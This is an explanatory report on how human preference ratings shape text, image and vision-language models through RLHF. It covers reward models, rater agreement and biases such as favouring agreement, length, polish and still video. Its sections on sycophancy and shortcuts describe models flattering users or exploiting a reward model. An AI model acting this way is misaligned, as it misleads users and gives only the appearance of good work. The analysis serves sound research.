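# How Human Feedback Shapes Model Behaviour in RLHF: Text, Image and Multimodal Models

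## How RLHF works and where its feedback loops lie

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People see two or more outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each output a single score. Training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. Developers apply the method to chatbots, image generators and models that answer questions about pictures.

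Many qualities that people want from a model, such as tact in a reply or beauty in a picture, are easy to recognise but hard to specify. Demonstrations help somewhat, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good demonstrations are expensive and that politeness, tone or creativity seldom have one correct answer for a model to copy. Choosing between two finished answers is often much easier than writing the ideal one.

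### One prompt through the pipeline

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?"

The process starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the question, the model might answer it or might write a second quiz question, which is just as plausible a continuation because web pages contain lists of quiz questions.

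In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. The fine-tuned model treats the question about South Africa as something to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-stage recipe most later work follows. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model for measuring how far later training changes the model.

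Next, people compare answers to the same prompt. In the PRISM example, one answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this holds as of the model's last update, and advises the reader to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second. The two answers and the label recording this choice form a preference pair. The preferred answer is correct, longer and more cautious, but the label does not show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. PRISM took its two answers from different models, whereas a developer usually samples them from the model being trained. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

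The reward model learns from these pairs. It is typically a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single score, and training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. After training, the reward model scores answers in place of a rater, including answers that nobody has read.

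In the last stage, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The policy answers the question about South Africa, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, which limits the size of each update, together with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. Some developers drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

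People write the demonstrations and make the comparisons, but the policy update uses a prediction of what those people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and they state that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values at large.

### From game clips to text, images and answers about images

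The first outputs that people compared in this way at scale were video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Others had learned rewards from human rankings before, but Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which made the method practical for large neural networks.

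Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to language models, training them to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. InstructGPT extended it to whatever prompts users typed. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A text model generates its output one token at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the rater reads the finished text.

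Most image generators in this literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024) puts the usual number of steps at 50 or more. The rater sees only the finished image. Diffusion models were hard to train with reinforcement learning because it normally needs the probability that the model gave to its own output, and nobody can compute that probability exactly for a finished diffusion image.

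Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, avoided the problem by not using reinforcement learning. Raters marked some 27,000 images from the generator Stable Diffusion as good or bad matches for prompts such as "two green dogs in a city". The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those that scored well. In human evaluations, the match between images and prompts improved by up to 47%, but image quality was slightly worse.

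Reinforcement learning proper followed in May 2023 with two independent papers, *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). Both treated each denoising step as a separate decision. The probability of a single step is easy to compute, but the reward arrives only with the final image, so one score has to guide 50 or more decisions. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) still builds on this formulation. Text models have a similar problem, since one score covers a whole answer, but a rater can see every token in that answer, whereas an image rater sees only the final picture and not the half-denoised images that led to it.

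Vision-language models take an image and text as input and answer in text. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) describes LLaVA-RLHF as the first large model of this kind trained with RLHF. The output is still a string of tokens, but whether it is right depends on the image. In one example, the image shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question asks for the rider's gender. The original model answered that the rider is a woman, and a fine-tuned version answered that the rider is a man. Someone who saw only the text could not fault either answer. Sun and colleagues therefore asked raters to choose the response with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image or the facts do not support), and to consider helpfulness only when responses tied. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. After RLHF, the model replied that the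 image shows a parked motorcycle and does not reveal the rider's gender, which is better but still assumes there is a rider.

Researchers use the word "vision" broadly. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that interpret images, models that create them and models that steer robots. In this report, "vision" mainly means the generation of images and video, and models that answer in text about images are called vision-language models.

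### Three loops

A feedback loop exists when a model's outputs influence its later training. RLHF contains three such loops, which differ in what they update and whether a person looks at the new outputs.

In the *within-run loop*, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the updated policy produces the next outputs. No rater takes part, and in the standard recipe the reward model stays fixed throughout. Lee and colleagues' procedure mostly lacks this loop, because their generator trained on a fixed set of images made by an earlier version of itself. Fan and colleagues suspect that this is why such training often yields over-saturated or unnatural pictures. In their own method, every batch comes from the current generator, so the reward model and the KL penalty apply to its current outputs. The policy can also learn to produce images that the original generator would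 hardly ever have made. However, the reward model learned from ratings of older outputs, and the further the policy moves from the original generator, the fewer of those rated outputs resemble what it now produces.

The *between-rounds loop* addresses this by sending new outputs back to people and refitting the reward model on their answers. In Christiano and colleagues' system it ran continuously, with the policy and the reward model training side by side. They also tested the system without the loop by collecting all comparisons at the start. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played very long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The comparisons in this test came from a simulated rater that always followed the true score, so human error cannot explain the result. The labels were correct for the agent's earlier play,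 but its play had since changed.

Later projects have repeated this loop less often than its importance would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues write that developers can repeat the comparison and policy stages indefinitely, yet most of their own comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues judged new rounds of ratings costly, with no guarantee that more data would make a weak reward model better at spotting hallucinations. Instead, they gave the reward model image captions so that it could check answers against a description.

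The *deployment loop* runs through the people who use a released model, and is the widest loop and the hardest to observe. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's test page, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that their data might be used for training. Those users influenced which requests the next model was trained on, but the contractors judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor may misread what a user wanted. Users' ratings can also enter the reward directly, as they did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

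A model's outputs can also become training data for another model, sometimes one from a different developer. Sun and colleagues started from LLaVA, which had been trained on about 150,000 GPT-4-written conversations about images. That version of GPT-4 was given captions and object positions but not the images, so some of its conversations described things that were not there. Sun and colleagues found no easy way to filter out these errors automatically. For the reinforcement learning stage, they used only the first question of each conversation to keep earlier false statements out of the context.

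### Human feedback, AI feedback and checked rewards

Any of these loops can run on a score that depends little or not at all on human raters. Black and colleagues ran the same training algorithm on several kinds of reward. In one experiment, the reward was the size of the image file after compression, which a program measures without human judgement. In another, it came from a predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. This is human feedback, although the raters had judged other images. In a further experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward was based on how similar the description was to the prompt. This is AI feedback, in which a model's judgement replaces a person's. It is cheap and needs no new annotation, but a detail in the image can earn reward only if LLaVA recognises it.

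With text, AI feedback often means that a language model compares two answers in place of a human rater. Verifiable rewards, which are checked automatically, need no such judge. Wu and colleagues list unit tests for computer code, exact matches with the known answer in mathematics, and the overlap between a region that a model marks in an image and the true region. They also include whether an image passes a set threshold of similarity to its prompt according to CLIP, a network that measures how well pictures and texts match. This last check fits the category less well than the others because CLIP is itself a learned model that makes errors. A fixed threshold does not remove those errors, so a policy could exploit CLIP much as it could exploit a reward model.

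In practice, developers combine sources of feedback. Sun and colleagues trained on human comparisons, but also subtracted reward for wrong answers to questions with known answers. They penalized length too, because they had noticed that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

It is harder to tell how much human comparisons still matter. Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a movement from RLHF towards verifiable rewards, which avoid the cost and subjectivity of human ratings. Liu and colleagues (2026) still call RLHF a central framework for aligning language models and class AI feedback and verifiable rewards as extensions of it. These accounts can both be right if developers choose the method by task, since a program can check a proof or a piece of code but not whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone. Surveys of published methods cannot establish what share of a current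 commercial model's training depends on human comparisons, and that share may well differ between laboratories.

Developers of image generators often reuse human preferences captured in existing reward models. Wu and colleagues name two such models, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score. Fan and colleagues had already used ImageReward to tune Stable Diffusion in 2023 instead of training their own reward model. The preferences that shape a generator may therefore come from people who never saw its images.

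## What human raters reward in texts, images and answers about images

Developers use preference labels to estimate which of two outputs better serves the person who asked, but each label only shows which one a rater picked under particular instructions. The rater's choice can differ from the output that serves that person better because of random error, disagreement between people, or systematic bias.

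Random error has no consistent direction. A rater may click on the wrong clip by mistake, or skim two near-identical summaries and pick more or less by chance. Disagreement arises when raters apply different standards. For example, one rater may consistently prefer portraits that look like photographs, while another prefers those that look like paintings. Systematic bias is a shared tendency to favour something other than quality. Raters comparing two videos of a dancer may keep choosing the one in which the dancer barely moves, because it has fewer visible flaws.

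Suppose raters would choose output A over output B with probability p, and a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random. The recorded probability p′ then satisfies p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If raters prefer A, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks its lead to 60% of its true size, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 20%. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, enough extra labels will still show that raters prefer A.

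Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share. In the Bradley–Terry model, if raters share a liking for some feature of output A, they pick A with probability p = σ(d + b), where d is the difference in quality, b is a constant representing the shared liking, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. When the outputs are equally good, d is zero and raters still pick A more than half the time. More labels only make the estimate of b more precise, and every pair in which the feature differs pushes training in the same direction.

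Disagreement between raters cancels out in the average label when they split evenly. But if 70% of them prefer painterly portraits, the average label favours that style, even though no rater has made a mistake. Whether to call this a bias depends on whom the model is meant to serve.

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, tested how random labelling errors affect a video generator by flipping some of its training labels. An automatic score for visual quality was 0.192 before preference training and 0.376 after training on the original labels. It reached 0.368 with 20% of labels flipped but only 0.250 with 40% flipped, below the 0.305 from discarding half the labels. The score for the amount of motion hardly changed in any of these runs. The flipped labels weakened what the generator learned but did not introduce a new behaviour.

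### How developers collect comparisons

The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT had passed a screening test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful outputs. Ouyang and colleagues gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and asked them to infer what the user wanted. When a request was potentially harmful, raters put helpfulness first in labelling the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

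*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collects image preferences through a web application in which people type their own prompts, see two images, and choose one or declare a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one. These raters know what they had in mind, whereas a hired contractor has to guess. With text, this arrangement may have a drawback, because a model can flatter the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, lists as an open question whether someone else should do the rating for that reason.

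For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional company and showed them four to nine images per prompt. The annotators scored each image for its match to the prompt and its fidelity (whether objects look right and the picture is free of errors), flagged harmful content, and then ranked the set. The written guide for annotators put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt in most cases, so a flawless picture that omits part of the request would usually rank above a complete one with a deformed hand.

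For version 2 of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), annotators ranked images from different generators with no fixed standard for acceptance, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). *HPSv3* (2025) describes much stricter quality control for a later version. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 test pairs, and annotators had to get at least 16 out of 20 right before starting work. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and training used only pairs where confidence in the shared choice exceeded 95%. The dataset also includes choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made on Discord.

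Raters of vision-language models still most often compare whole answers. Those for LLaVA-RLHF were told to give the most weight to hallucinations. MM-RLHF (2025) is much larger, with about 120,000 comparisons, and its raters also judged separate aspects of each answer. The raters for RLHF-V (2023) instead rewrote the passages that did not match the picture, which produced about 1,400 corrected answers.

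These instructions partly determine what raters reward. When choosing the "better" output, an image annotator following the ImageReward guide will often forgive a missing object, whereas a LLaVA-RLHF rater is supposed to penalise an invented one. The type of feedback requested also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people's preferences can differ between types of feedback, so scoring outputs one by one may not rank them in the same order as comparing them.

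Researchers keep using the public collections for years. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on few-step image generators, uses both Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2. The sizes given below for these two collections come from that paper.

| Collection | Source | Size | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers each | 72.6% between training raters |
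| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | 8,878 prompts, 136,892 pairs | 65.3% between annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | *FestDPO* | 58,960 prompts, 851,293 pairs | Outsiders predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy (earlier version) |
| HPD v2 | *FestDPO* | About 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs | Lower when generators are similar in quality |
| HPDv3 | *HPSv3* | 1.17 million comparisons | Training pairs selected for confidence above 95% |

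Commercial laboratories publish far less. Lambert puts the price of a smaller preference data contract at about $500,000, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Published measurements of bias therefore come from a few public datasets, some several years old, and raters working on current commercial models may have different biases.

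### What agreement rates measure

Agreement among the raters in these text and image projects mostly falls between 65% and 77%, compared with 50% for two people choosing at random between two outputs. Many of the ratings could therefore reflect mistakes or real differences in preference.

How often raters agree depends heavily on the pairs they compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. *Human Preference Score v2* reports the same pattern for images, with lower agreement when the generators are similar in quality. A low rate may therefore mean that raters were careless, or only that the outputs were close. Agreement also depends on the number of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that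 the researchers agreed with hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, but raters were picking the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%.

Some of the disagreement between raters is error that extra effort can remove. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, although discussion may also have made people conform. Using the most common choice among three raters, instead of one rater's choice, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

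Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so the choice of raters made little difference within this team. This result is weak evidence of how closely the team's preferences match the public's.

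Predicting which image a user will prefer is easier for someone who knows what the user had in mind. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict which image a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen. The predictions scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (above half because the scoring gives partial credit around ties). Agreement between raters also varies with the type of prompt. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) had people compare grids of images and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.57 and 0.58 for two sets of photo captions but 0.33 for a third set of prompts. On some prompts where the three annotators did not agree at all, both generators had produced relevant images.

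Agreement rates cannot reveal a bias that all raters share. If every rater picks the brighter picture, agreement is perfect. The 95% threshold for HPDv3 removes rating mistakes and pairs that raters disagree on, but it keeps the pairs where their shared taste is strongest. To find a shared bias, researchers have to look at what the preferred outputs have in common.

### Text: agreement with the user, length and formatting

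*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known analysis of this kind, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, better structured or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each comparison was coded as +1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression estimated each feature's weight in the human choice. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted the choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features therefore captured most of what a large reward model could learn from these labels.

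With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted more. The regression shows that raters also favoured truthfulness, although the result is often retold as evidence that people prefer flattery to truth. When one answer is more flattering and the other more truthful, the rater's choice depends on how far the answers differ on each quality and on whether the rater can tell what is true.

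Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. They had a language model grade answers from three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and also judge whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 prompt–response pairs, the model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

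In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The hh-rlhf figure is close to the maximum of 56% in the 2023 regression, which held other features constant, so the two studies differ more in interpretation than in results.

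The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in hh-rlhf, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like to be agreed with. Their evidence supports this conclusion, with two reservations. First, answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better in other ways. Second, a reward model does not receive the validity judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that, if most claims in its training data are correct, it can learn to reward agreement even with false claims.

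The influence of length and formatting on raters is hard to measure. Lambert lists both among the common biases in preference data, along with prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice, but gives no rates. Conciseness and clear structure were among the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues analysed, none of which moved the odds by more than 6 points. Length was not among those features, and much of its appeal may have been attributed to others, such as informativeness and rigour. Counting how often the longer answer wins would overstate the effect of length, since longer answers often contain more useful information. A better test would compare answers with the same content at different lengths. Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy, which seems right, because a program can count words and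 bullet points but cannot easily tell whether praise was deserved.

### Images and video: polish and stillness

An image generator's guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images one generator made at a scale of 9 to those it made at a scale of 3. High guidance worsens FID, a statistic that measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. When the researchers ranked nine models on captions of everyday photographs, the human ranking was almost the reverse of the FID ranking, with a correlation of −0.900.

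Both results show that raters reward something other than resemblance to real photographs, but they do not establish that people dislike realism. FID ignores the prompt, and in the ImageReward study its correlation with human rankings of six models was close to zero rather than negative. Colour is one candidate for what raters reward, because strong guidance tends to produce saturated, high-contrast pictures. However, strong guidance also changes composition and the match to the prompt, and these comparisons do not separate the effects.

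There is better evidence that raters reward polish in images. Many users add phrases such as "8k" or "highly detailed" to their prompts. Xu and colleagues found that annotators generally scored images higher when such phrases made up more of the prompt, even on how well the images matched the text. The phrases may not be the only cause, since people who use them may also ask for easier subjects. PickScore, a reward model that Kirstain and colleagues built by training CLIP on users' choices, often picked more attractive images than the original CLIP did, though these sometimes matched the prompt less closely.

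The methods used to collect ratings partly build in a preference for conventional beauty. Xu and colleagues count departure from mainstream aesthetic taste as a fault in image generators, along with distorted bodies and missing objects. Testing annotators against the shared judgement of professional artists, as was done for HPDv3, also selects for a common taste. People who have good reason to want an ugly, flat or washed-out picture have little influence on such data.

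Video raters can also avoid flaws by choosing the clip with less motion. Current generators make clean slow-motion clips, but their clips with faster movement often have distorted limbs or flicker. Wu, Kag and colleagues observed that annotators shown two independently generated clips often chose the nearly static one, even when the other contained the motion described in the prompt. The researchers compare this to the preference for longer answers in text.

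Their measured evidence is the labels' effect on a generator. On 419 prompts about people in motion, an automatic score for the amount of movement fell from 83.7 to 72.6 after DPO on ordinary pairs, while visual quality improved. The team then made pairs with similar movement by adding noise to a real video and having the generator restore it twice. After training on raters' choices between these clips, the score was 80.0. The number of usable pairs and the training method were the same, so most of the loss seems to come from differences in motion within the ordinary pairs. However, the new clips were also based on real videos with plenty of movement, which alone may have taught the generator to produce more movement.

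### Answers about images: detail that nobody checked

A rater who compares answers about a photograph can check every claim against the picture, but a paragraph of description may contain a dozen claims about objects, colours, counts and positions, and each one requires another look. A fluent answer with three extra details seems more helpful than a plain one until the rater notices that one of the details is wrong. Raters who are tired or hurried will tend to reward the extra detail. The errors they miss bias the ratings in one direction, because an unnoticed error always benefits the answer that contains it.

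The evidence for this is mostly indirect. LLaVA-RLHF's rating instructions and length penalty suggest that its developers expected such a problem, but neither measures how often raters missed an error. A direct test would need pairs of answers with known mistakes, some easy to spot by checking the picture and others not.

### What one label leaves out

Most feedback interfaces collect more information than training uses. Some early projects asked raters to choose among eight degrees of preference, then kept only which of the two outputs they preferred. ImageReward's annotators scored every image on several aspects and ticked boxes for distorted bodies or blur, but its reward model was trained on the rankings. Training on a single preference label rewards everything in the preferred output and penalises everything in the rejected one. If the preferred description of an image contains four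 correct statements and mentions a dog that isn't there, training rewards the mention of the dog along with the correct statements.

Wu, Kag and colleagues measured how common such mixtures are in video. They cut five-second clips into one-second segments and asked raters to judge each pair of segments. In over 60% of clip pairs, each clip won at least one segment. Whole-clip labels wasted much of the raters' work because only about 10,000 of 30,000 pairs produced a winner and the rest were ties. With segment labels, more than 80% of clip pairs had at least one segment that training could use.

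Training on segment labels for 10,000 pairs gave better visual quality than training on whole-clip labels for 30,000 pairs made in the same way (0.376 against 0.341), and the two sets took a similar amount of time to annotate. To check whether raters simply judge short segments more carefully, the team combined the segment labels into one majority label per clip and trained on that. The advantage disappeared (0.342), so the benefit came from knowing where each clip was better.

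For still images, the same paper describes a dataset by Liang and colleagues in which raters mark flawed regions and the words of the prompt that the picture fails to match. Similarly, in RLHF-V, raters correct passages in answers about images, and the original and corrected answers form a preference pair. The two answers differ mainly in the passages the rater changed, so length, tone and level of detail stay nearly the same and can have little influence on the label. Matching the videos likewise keeps raters from rewarding stillness, because both clips move alike.

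Correcting an answer takes more effort than choosing between two, which helps to explain why RLHF-V has about 1,400 examples and MM-RLHF has about 120,000. If the rater overlooks a hallucination, it remains in both the original and the corrected version, so the pair provides no training signal about it.

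## How comparisons become a reward score

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns preference labels into scores, goes back to 1952, when two statisticians published it for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two outputs y and y′, it sets

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

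Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred output and y_l the rejected one. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss and barely changes the network. If it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is about seven times as large.

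Suppose raters choose an answer with a concrete example over an otherwise identical answer without one 62% of the time. Of every 100 pairs, 62 push the gap between the two scores up and 38 push it down. These effects balance when the predicted probability is also 62%, at a gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If the raters were unanimous, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. Developers have usually guarded against such overfitting by training on the data only once, although Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helps.

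Only differences between scores carry meaning, because adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt. So a reward model can rank two condolence letters written for the same request, but its scores do not show whether either letter is better than an answer to a tax question.

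### One scale for every rater

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one scale and that their choices are consistent with one another. If A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, the score gaps add up to 0.98, so the model predicts that A beats C about 73% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern, because a rater may compare A with B on tone but A with C on accuracy.

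Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. Imagine 100 raters, of whom 60 prefer short replies and 40 prefer detailed ones, and each picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. Short replies then win 58% of comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of 0.32 in their favour. Fitted separately, each group would have a gap of 2.2 in favour of the kind it prefers. The shared score represents a mild preference that none of the raters holds, and it would be the same if all 100 each chose short replies 58% of the time.

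With three groups of raters, the average can hide all of their preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three pictures A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Raters then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three pictures the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either picture winning in every pair.

Separating such groups requires knowing who made each choice. Pick-a-Pic records user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. *HPSv3* keeps a single scale but attaches an uncertainty to each score, which reduces the effect of inconsistent labels without recording who disagreed with whom.

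Averaging still captures what people have in common. On the HPD v2 test set, two people chose the same image 78.1% of the time, while one person matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The reward model in *Human Preference Score v2* matched that ranking 83.3% of the time, so it predicts average taste better than one person's choice predicts another's. This is useful to a developer who offers everyone the same model, but less useful to a user with unusual taste.

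### What each kind of reward model can perceive

For text, the reward model is usually a language model with a scalar head, a small layer that outputs the score. The network condenses the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B), and the head computes a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues note that if the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting the head is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the lists for the two answers being compared. The score can reflect tone, structure and any facts the network learned in pretraining, but not anything outside the text, such as whether a cited paper exists, unless the network has learned it.

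Many image scorers start from CLIP, which encodes the picture and the prompt separately, each as one vector. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), the Human Preference Score is computed by fine-tuning CLIP on people's choices, then multiplying the cosine of the angle between the two vectors by 100. PickScore also fine-tunes CLIP. A detail can affect the score only if the vectors preserve it. They usually preserve the subject and overall style, but may lose which of two dogs is wearing the hat.

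ImageReward combines BLIP, a network that can use image features when processing text, with a small scoring network. Fan and colleagues tested how well ImageReward and BLIP's own similarity score predicted human judgements of colour, count, location and composition, and of images for complex user prompts. ImageReward did better on all five sets, by between 1.6 and 12 percentage points. However, *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) reports that scorers fine-tuned on preferences lose the general image-labelling ability of CLIP and BLIP. These scorers can also overlook distorted objects.

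A vision-language model with a scalar head processes the image and all the words together. The same design can score a generated picture against its prompt, as HPSv3 does, or an answer against the picture it describes. The head can use only the information represented in the layer beneath it. Li and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen vision-language model without any human preference labels. They taught it to score a web caption above a copy with an altered fact, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. The last layer was never the best one to read from, and in one model an earlier layer raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Even when the image is an input, the score may not depend on it, because a head can learn to score from the text alone.

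Newer *generative reward models* write out an assessment of both outputs and end with a verdict, A or B. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains one by reinforcement learning, with one point for a verdict that matches the human label and one for following the required format. Training starts with text preferences, which are much more plentiful, and then moves to images. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images, rose from 66.6% to 75.9%. Writing out the assessment lets the model count objects or check claims one at a time, but the model cannot recover a detail that its image encoder missed.

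On a benchmark of mixed text and image tasks, Li and colleagues found that their largest frozen model scored 64.6% when it judged outputs by writing an assessment, and 59.9% with a linear head. Writing assessments takes more compute, because the model has to write one for each order in which the outputs are presented, while the head needs only one pass per output.

### Shortcuts and the case of length

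A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the preferred output in the training pairs but is not what makes it better. Because labels do not include the rater's reason, the model can reduce its loss by using any feature that separates preferred outputs from rejected ones. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a head to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy. The head scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and when choosing among candidate captions, it consistently picked the ones with more hallucinations.

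Length is the classic shortcut in text. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) is usually cited for the correlation between an answer's length and its chance of being preferred in RLHF data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of this correlation reflects real informativeness, citing evidence that the reward rises little beyond roughly 100 tokens.

To vary such features without changing the content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and of language models acting as judges. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the more list-like answer in 89.5%. Across all five features, they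 disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

When only one answer in the reward models' training data used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. Any positive gap ranks the list first when the content is equal, so a moderate preference among raters can become a nearly fixed ranking. But people also mostly preferred the lists in the rewritten pairs, and reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time, so the models had largely learned the raters' own taste. For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, disagreement exceeded 50%, even though annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time. These two are better examples of shortcuts, because raters do not endorse either feature in isolation. The rewriting may have changed other qualities too, and 100 pairs is a small sample.

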